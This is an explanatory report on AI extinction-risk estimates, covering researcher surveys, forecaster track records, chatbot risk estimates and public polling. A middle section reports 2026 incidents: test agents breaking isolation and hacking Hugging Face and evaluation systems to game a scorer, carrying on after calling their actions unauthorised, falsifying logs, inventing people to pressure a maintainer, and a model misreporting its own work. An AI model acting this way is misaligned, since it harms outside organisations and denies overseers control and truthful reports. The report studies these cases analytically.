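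Researchers like Dietterich could still have lowered the median if they had answered. About 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave less than 5% to an extremely bad outcome. So of every 100 people who looked, 85 answered, and about 36 of those gave less than 5%. If we make the extreme assumption that the other 15 would all have said 0%, the total below 5% rises to 51, and the median falls to just under 5%.

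Much less is known about the roughly 85% of invited researchers who did not take part. AI Impacts cites a review of 199 surveys which suggests that response rates near 10% are normal for mailing lists of this size, so its 15% is respectable. Still, half of the respondents gave 5% or more, which shows only that about 7% of all those invited hold that view. Applying the result to the others relies on signs that they ignored the invitation for reasons unrelated to their views. Some of the known gaps in response would tend to lower the survey's estimates, since researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded less often than others and gave higher estimates.

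Self-selection had a far stronger effect at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who had given Carlsmith's premises much higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the talk. The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023.

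Most of that gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Of the 89, 93% agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. The question also differed from the researchers' version. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and were given seven ranges, only two of them wholly below 20%. Someone with no number in mind who picked the middle option would have chosen 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip".

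An hour of talk and discussion then raised the mean estimate from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among people who had heard only a little about the subject, estimates rose by an average of 12 points and none fell. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The result needs repeating because the groups were small and Soares was both speaker and co-author, but it fits the other evidence that newcomers don't hold their estimates firmly.

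### The forecasters' record on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concludes that participants underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. Three questions concerned tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

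| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. Grey and Segerie describe how the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters in 2021 to predict progress on the MMLU benchmark, where the best score was then 44%. The forecasters expected 57.1%, but the result was 67.5%. But forecasters don't underestimate every technology. In the 2022 tournament, both groups were far too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

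The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than the public, but the typical individual did no better than simply assuming no change or continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, though not clearly better than continuing the trend.

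The Metaculus employee had hoped that people with a good record on short-run AI questions would be better guides to the risk. So far the tournament offers little support for this. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and found no significant correlation between accuracy and views on any long-run risk. The test was fairly weak, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, many were about unlikely events that did not happen, and the groups scored so similarly that there was little difference in skill to compare with their views.

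On the four AI questions, however, the experts, who were also more worried about extinction, gave a higher probability each time to what actually happened. If the four questions had been independent, the ratios in the table would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on whether AI would improve faster than expected. Treated as one surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of two to four.

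Even that is evidence about AI's abilities, which are only part of the risk. The median sceptic in the institute's 2023 study already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people almost everywhere in the economy by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase a risk estimate that depends on it by only a ninth. Faster progress could matter more, because it would leave more years of danger before 2100 and less time to prepare. But the sceptics' low risk estimates came mostly from their view that people would keep control or survive, which no benchmark has tested.

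No forecast of human-level AI itself has yet had a clear outcome to score either, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They add that someone can be well calibrated on precise questions about next year but badly calibrated on vague ones about the distant future. They also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions of when AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

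### When similar answers are not independent

Combining forecasts works because different people's errors tend to cancel out, but the errors they share remain however many people are asked. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ, then n answers carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the answers of the 1,321 researchers who responded to the general extinction question in 2023 would carry as much information as about ten independent ones. Such a survey can measure researchers' average opinion precisely and still provide little information about the risk.

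The errors in risk estimates are probably correlated. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. titotal describes how a prominent thinker's rough guess of 5% can become the moderate position, because others start from it and don't want to stray far. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% was a number someone else had suggested to him. Tournaments can add to the problem. In a 2022 tournament, participants earned rewards for predicting each other's long-run forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect future participants to stay close to the medians now that they are public. The estimates could then converge even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

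An extreme case is Kauk (November 2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question in its general wording. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning-length settings.

| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models (2026) | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5–15.8% |
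| 1,321 AI researchers (2023) | 5% | 16.2% | 0–70% |

Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent, which makes their close agreement weaker evidence for a figure near 10%. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published surveys, and adjust the models' behaviour by similar methods. Surveys, experts, researchers or the like were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. If the correlation between any two models' errors were 0.5, all 241 would count as about two independent answers, and even those two would mostly reflect what people had already written. Experts disagree about the figure, but someone who gets 10% from several chatbots could easily conclude that they agree.

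Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain if the models' estimates simply average human writing. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate was about 7% among the cheapest models and 13% among the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed a model's estimate but raised the upper end of its plausible range. More capable models may assess the danger better, or they may just have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk. The second explanation would fit another finding, that 88% of the answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause and almost none gave misuse.

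Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published figures from the training data. This test will become harder as models write more of the literature. Language models wrote most of the first draft of RAND's report on forecasting, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it, and later models may well learn from that text.

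## What do the incidents of 2026 say about the larger risk?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the sceptics objected that the case for extinction by AI rested on theory, with few real examples. In 2026 developers and outside evaluators reported many cases in which AI agents did things nobody had authorised, sometimes knowingly. The known damage was small. The cases are strong evidence that present systems will break rules to finish a task. Whether they should also make anyone think permanent human disempowerment is more likely depends on how likely such incidents would be even if people keep control.

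### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could attack software, and the models had weaker safeguards than its products do. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some found a way to leave each other messages in an internal service that supplied software, and to reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

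About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

The investigators think the agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

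OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. Some agents also recognised that they were exceeding their limits. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on. Others looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR assessed contained small falsifications.

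People at OpenAI made the incident easier. One team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July did not know how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. But the agents still had to exploit several unknown flaws to get out, because nobody had left the internet open to them.

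The agents obtained some private data and the credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. On 19 July, agents also took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) says that they were targeting the automated systems that evaluate models, but did not affect the records those systems review. An alert then led OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face attack, a week after it had happened.

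METR took no payment for its inquiry, but it had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. Its account of the motive is the best available, though it is based largely on what the agents wrote.

### Anthropic's breaches and the British tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Human error played a much larger part here. Anthropic had instructed the models to break into a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them with access.

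The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the systems showed the year 2026. The package ran on 15 real computers. The newest model, an internal one, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

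Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems reasonable for a model that believes it is in an exercise. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, although in two of its runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more deliberate deception. In late July it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

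AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters and never told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look unsolvable within the rules. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed to complete the task. AISI infers that the agents were trying to complete the task and that the deception was a by-product. It cannot say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

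In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. It counts as misalignment in this report, even though people set the task.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cases since October

In the fourth case, which did not depend on a faulty test, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after planning to release it in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its authorised task without checking back and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. None of the reports mentions harm to outsiders. OpenAI has not established the cause, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making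 a model persist with hard tasks and keeping it within its limits. OpenAI will keep the base model and train it further to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

More cases have come out since. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of which the company had discovered months after they happened. In one of them, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, after questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI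 suspects this behaviour was a side effect of training against hidden malicious instructions.

The full number of incidents is unknown. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had internally admitted at least 80 cases, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI disputes the suit's account. The problem probably isn't confined to two developers. In October about 40 agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for confidential material. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the experimenters, Trajectory Labs, had set an impossible task and repeatedly ordered the agents never to give up. Trajectory Labs says it used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

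### How much should a credence move?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The claim here is that the world is headed for a catastrophic loss of control, and the evidence is the incidents.

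Suppose the incidents are three times as likely in a world headed for loss of control as in one where people stay in charge. Someone who initially puts the chance of loss of control at 5% has odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or about 14%. For someone who starts at 0.1%, odds of 1 to 999 become 3 to 999, or about 0.3%. The table also includes two other ratios and a starting probability of 25%, the concerned group's initial median in the 2023 study.

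| Credence before | Ratio of 1.2 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 5% | 6% | 14% | 34% |
| 25% | 29% | 50% | 77% |

With a ratio of 3, the most worried person moves by 25 percentage points and the sceptic by only 0.2. Both have tripled their odds, so the sceptic isn't ignoring the evidence. In terms of odds, they remain as far apart as before. Incidents can bring two people closer in this sense only if they disagree about the ratio.

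Applying the ratio again for every incident would be a mistake, because the incidents are far from independent. Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's report and AISI's, the developers use similar training methods, and Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. After the first case, further ones were likely in either kind of world. Four independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3 each would multiply to 81 and raise a person's estimate from 5% to 81%, but these incidents don't justify so large a change.

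### Why people dispute the factor

We have no data on how often worlds that stay safe produce incidents like these. One person might give the incidents a 90% chance in a world headed for loss of control and a 30% chance in a safe one, a likelihood ratio of 3. Another might agree on the 90% but put the chance in a safe world at 75%, because developers ran vast numbers of hacking tests with safeguards off and some tasks impossible. That lowers the ratio to 1.2. Because no probability exceeds 100%, anyone who uses a ratio of 3 must believe that a safe world had at most a one-in-three chance of producing the incidents.

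People also find it hard to recall what they expected before they heard the news. They can check their reasoning by asking how a quiet year would have changed their estimate. Given the 90% and 30% above, someone who started at 5% would have had to drop to about 0.7% if 2026 had passed without such incidents. Anyone who would have stayed near 5% can't consistently claim that the incidents nearly tripled their credence.

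The 2023 study offers a rough comparison. It asked participants how they would respond if testers found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. Their answers imply a ratio of about 10 for the median sceptic, 1 for the concerned group's median, 1.1 for the sceptic Blake and 1.5 for the more worried Yael. The incidents of 2026 are weaker evidence than that finding would be. The agents acquired access that nobody had given them, but Anthropic's models never copied themselves out, and AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. A ratio of 3 for these incidents is therefore high compared with Blake's and Yael's ratios, but not compared with the median sceptic's.

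The ratio could even be below 1. OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot" and has since tightened isolation and monitoring. If a safe outcome is more likely in worlds where early warnings do little harm, the incidents are partly good news. A ratio of 0.8 would lower a credence of 5% to about 4%.

Trends in the models' behaviour would be better evidence than a count of incidents, but the trends conflict. The newest of Anthropic's three models behaved best, though the company warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. When AISI later tested OpenAI's models on simulated targets, the newest behaved worst. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5 completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in none of its runs (in a smaller set of tests), GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. OpenAI's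 standard safeguards were off, and the models may have behaved differently because they recognised the simulation.

Investigating the causes could narrow the dispute. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes would work. The ratio should be near 1 if the behaviour came from a few badly scored tasks and disappeared once developers corrected them, and much higher if it kept returning in new forms.

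### Speculative mechanisms or failed tests?

People who take the incidents as a serious sign point out that the behaviour matches the old prediction that AI systems would gather resources and resist correction. The agents at OpenAI collected credentials, some for the group's general use rather than their own tasks, and tried to tamper with the system that graded them. The blogger thezvi describes similar behaviour by OpenAI's models as an early form of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of different goals to lead to the same means. Wiener's worry about machines that act faster than people can follow also fits a week in which nobody at OpenAI connected the signs.

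Others see the incidents as contained test failures that are weak evidence about permanent disempowerment. The companies had switched off safeguards and told the agents to hack something. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal settings. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, but that is hard to reconcile with a government institute finding similar behaviour in its own tests.

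The second reading fits Anthropic's cases best and GPT-6.1 Astra worst, because OpenAI was preparing that model for ordinary customers. It doesn't fit the hospital data case well either, because the model was working on a research task. Developers will also keep using powerful agents internally with fewer safeguards, so a failure that occurs only under those conditions can still matter. The incidents show that misalignment is real and hard to remove, but not that misaligned systems could overpower people trying to stop them.

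Of Carlsmith's six premises, the incidents bear most directly on the difficulty of building safe systems, which he puts at 40%. Raising that to 60% would increase his total from 5.1% to 7.7%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Even raising it to 100% would give only 12.8%, a ratio of about 2.7. A reader who starts from Carlsmith's numbers and adopts a ratio of 3 must therefore think that the incidents also support other premises, such as the premise that people would fail to contain a misbehaving system.

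The evidence on containment is mixed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and OpenAI missed its own agents' activity for weeks. But a volunteer stopped the worst of AISI's cases, and automatic scanners removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. Those defences worked against agents that were mostly trying to pass a test, and nobody knows how well they would work against more capable agents that expected resistance.

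Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this kind could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. His forecast about capability goes beyond what the incidents demonstrated, and even a takeover of the internet would fall short of permanent disempowerment. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* also describes how people can now see rogue AI where there is none. When failures hit American airlines, a bank and Microsoft in November, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence was responsible. Investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

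### Is the risk still remote?

AI agents have already evaded their limits and broken into other people's systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the first two disclosures did not establish a pattern across the industry but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". AISI and OpenAI have since reported more cases, so the risk is now an ordinary near-term concern with identifiable victims and known causes.

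Stuart Russell says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. Hindustan Times reports that a UN scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's situation arguably met that definition for some days in July. It did not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI was able to stop the runs once it understood what was happening.

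Whether permanent disempowerment still counts as remote depends on how likely a person thought it was before the incidents. If the incidents triple the odds, someone who began at 0.1% still thinks it very improbable, while someone who began at 5% now sees a risk of about one in seven and can hardly call it remote on grounds of probability. The incidents also provide little evidence about when it would happen. But they weaken one reason for calling it remote, the belief that AI systems would never knowingly act against their developers' wishes unless someone designed them to.

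## How have public and expert judgements compared over time?

Since 2015, between about a quarter and three-quarters of Americans, depending on the wording of the question, have told pollsters that AI could wipe out humanity or that they worry it might. The median AI researcher puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 5% or 10%. These figures are hard to compare because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups for the probability of the same AI disaster, and the public gave the lower number.

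Public worry has also risen less than the poll headlines suggest. It rose between 2015 and early 2023, but on the extinction question YouGov has repeated since then, it was about the same in April 2026 as in April 2023.

### Polls on AI as a threat to humanity

In a 2015 telephone poll, Monmouth University asked one of the first usable questions. Monmouth University (2023) asked it again two months after ChatGPT came out, and the polling firm YouGov (2023) started a second series that April. Most of the other American questions in the table were asked only once.

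| Date | Pollster and sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2015 | Monmouth University, 1,005 adults | Worried that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 44% |
| April 2019 | HarrisX, 1,004 registered voters | AI is a threat to the human race | 57% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University, 805 adults | Same question as in 2015 | 55% |
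| April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 46% |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, 4,415 adults | AI is a potential threat to civilization | 61% |
| November 2023 | YouGov, 1,989 adults | Same question as in April 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | YouGov, 1,110 adults | Same question | 36% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | Same question | 37% |
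| June 2025 | YouGov, 1,112 adults | Same question | 43% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 adults | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov, 1,099 adults | Same question as in April 2023 | 45% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico/Public First, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
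| 30 September 2026 (published) | Quinnipiac University, adults | Concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% |
| October 2026 | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, adults | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

The shares of respondents who were worried or concerned combine the answers "very" and "somewhat". Some figures come from news reports: Palmer (2019) for HarrisX, *Poll: 61% of Americans say AI threatens humanity’s future* (2023) for Reuters/Ipsos, and MarketingProfs for YouGov's late-2024 poll.

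The figures in the last column rise steeply to Quinnipiac's 73%, but the ABC poll found 33% only weeks later. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in that time, and the two polls count different answers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts everyone who is at least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. The ABC poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, counts only respondents who called the risk high.

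Politico's poll gives an idea of how much such choices matter. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of respondents called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Without the "moderate" answers, the headline figure falls from 63% to 37%, close to ABC's 33%.

Politico also polled Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24 reports that more than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk, and nearly two-thirds did in Canada, France and the United Kingdom. Support for pausing AI development ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom. Many people outside the United States therefore share the worry, although one round of polling can't show whether it is growing there.

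### Which trends rest on the same question?

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare. Monmouth and YouGov provide nearly all such data on views about extinction in the United States.

Monmouth's increase of 11 points is too large to attribute to sampling error. The margins of error were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, which combine to a margin of 6 to 8 points for the difference. This is a range because Monmouth adjusted only the 2023 margin for its sample design. The wording of the extinction question stayed the same, but in 2023 Monmouth added questions before it about ChatGPT, news articles written by AI and students cheating. Answers to the questions that came before these additions, about jobs, quality of life and whether AI does more harm than good, barely changed. The added questions may therefore account for some of the extra worry about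 extinction.

In YouGov's series, concern fell 10 points between April 2023 and December 2024, then rose 9 points by April 2026. Both changes are larger than sampling error would explain. The first reading came soon after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and concern may have faded as news coverage did. British data fit this explanation. YouGov (2023) found that the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose 10 points in 2023, after six years of tracking.

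Researchers' views moved differently from the public's. Around December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers and YouGov surveyed the public. The researchers' median probability of an existential catastrophe had just doubled to 10%, while the public's concern was at the lowest point in the series. The divergence was modest, since the researchers' mean had risen by only about two percentage points since 2023, but it counts against the idea that either group simply follows the other.

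Pollsters have also repeated several questions about AI's effects in general. The Pew Research Center's figures in the next table come from a blog post, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The figures on worry come from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

| Answer | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI would do society more harm than good (Cambridge Reports, then Monmouth) | 39% in 1987, 42% in 2015 | 41% in January 2023 |
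| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 37% in 2021 | 52% in mid-2026 |
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News, registered voters) | 56% in late 2023 | 63% in December 2025 |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | 34% in December 2024, 47% in June 2025 | 46% in April 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | About the same in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |

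General unease about AI has grown since about 2021, and the evidence for this is better than the evidence that fear of extinction has grown.

The effect of the events of 2026 on opinion is less clear. SmarterArticles claims that belief in the danger "rose on cue" in September, after Jacob Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's warnings, but its only evidence is a comparison of Politico's 63% with Yahoo's 53% from the previous October, and the two polls asked different questions. YouGov's latest result in the table predates the attack on Hugging Face. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September and got nearly the same answers, which suggests that the summer's incidents and the September warnings had little effect on the general mood. They could still have increased fear of extinction, since Monmouth's respondents became more worried about extinction between 2015 and 2023 without becoming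 more pessimistic about AI overall.

A gap between the political parties may also have opened. In an August 2023 poll reported by the radio station WIOD (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In an October 2026 ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans called the risk of extinction high. Between the two polls, President Trump called the warnings a hoax. But the questions are too different to show how much each party's views changed, and Republicans may always have been more willing to call extinction possible than to call it a high risk.

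The same problem affects comparisons by age. In 2023 Monmouth found more worry about extinction among people aged 55 and over (61%) than among those under 35 (46%). In the 2026 polls, younger adults were more likely than older adults to say that AI is bad for society and is developing too fast, but those questions were not about extinction.

### Studies that asked both groups

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a direct comparison based on its 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public (51%) felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of the experts.

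The experts were far more optimistic than the public about AI in general, but this doesn't show that they thought extinction was less likely. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, many researchers who expected good outcomes still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more useful for this comparison because every group gave a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public gave a 35% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

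The gap looks smaller when expressed as a yearly risk. If the chance is the same every year, 35% by the end of 2050 is about 1.7% a year, and 62% is about 3.9%. The experts therefore think such a disaster is a little over twice as likely in any given year. Small yearly risks add up over 24 years, and people without practice in forecasting may underestimate how much.

The public and experts are closer on which harms worry them most. In April 2026, YouGov's respondents were most often "very concerned" about deepfakes (63%), while 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race. Researchers also ranked false information first in AI Impacts' surveys, and in another survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Similarly, Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6% of voters listed AI among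 their two top issues, although 27% thought human extinction from AI likely.

The public and researchers still differ widely on the pace of AI development. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, only 34% of researchers preferred slower progress. The gap seems to have narrowed since then, as more than half of the researchers in the survey Sandle reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems.

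### Why the public sounds more alarmed but gives lower numbers

Much of the contradiction disappears when we separate the share of people who see a risk from the probability they assign to it. Suppose 63 of 100 people put the risk of extinction at 10% and call that "moderate", and the other 37 put it at 1%. A newspaper could truthfully report that 63% see at least a moderate risk, although the group's median estimate is 10% and its mean is 6.7%.

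AI researchers might produce similar headlines if they answered in words. In 2024, 51% of them put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. If "moderate" starts at 10% and "significant" at 25%, the matching shares of the public in Politico's poll are 63% and 37%. That would make the public only somewhat more worried than the researchers. These thresholds are a guess, because Politico didn't ask people what number they had in mind.

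In the public poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", while in 2023 no more than about one researcher in twenty gave a probability above 70%. No reasonable choice of thresholds explains this difference. Some of the 17% may have answered without much thought, as a few people do in any online poll, but the share who expect this outcome is probably higher among the public than among researchers.

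#### Loose use of "likely"

People also seem to use the word "likely" loosely. In Yahoo's October 2025 poll, 61% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central (2025). Five months later, 54% of YouGov (2026) respondents said AI would probably become more intelligent than people or already was. These predictions contradict each other, yet the shares add up to 115%. The samples were different and some people may have changed their minds, but it looks as if many will call almost any prediction about AI "somewhat likely". Yahoo's 53% for the destruction of humanity, which came from the same list of predictions, may be inflated for the same reason.

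In the Wave 9 forecasts, the public put the chance of AI killing at least 50 people by 2050 at 35%. Human extinction would also meet that threshold, so nobody can consistently give extinction by 2050 a higher probability. If the 35% is a median, as the experts' figure is, at least half of the public should put extinction by then at 35% or less. This also suggests that many of the people who told Yahoo that AI was "likely" to destroy humanity meant either a later date or a probability well under one half.

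#### Concern without a high probability

YouGov's and Quinnipiac's questions don't measure probability, because someone can be very concerned about a 1% risk if the outcome is bad enough. People also worry about many possible catastrophes at once. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did.

Thinking that AI is likely to cause extinction seems to make surprisingly little difference to what voters want politicians to work on. In Jain's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction from AI likely but didn't rank AI among their top two issues. About 2% did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely. Among the other voters, about one in eighteen ranked AI that high. The comparison is rough because the figures are rounded.

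SmarterArticles concludes that most people don't hold this belief as a conviction, and notes that the largest protest about AI safety, in London in February 2026, drew only about 300 people. Feeling powerless might also keep people from protesting. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, worries most about losing his job. He compared the larger fear to the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

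#### Lower expectations of progress

Many people don't expect AI to improve much. In April 2026 YouGov asked whether AI was better than professionals at various tasks, and whether it would be in ten years.

| Task | AI is better now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
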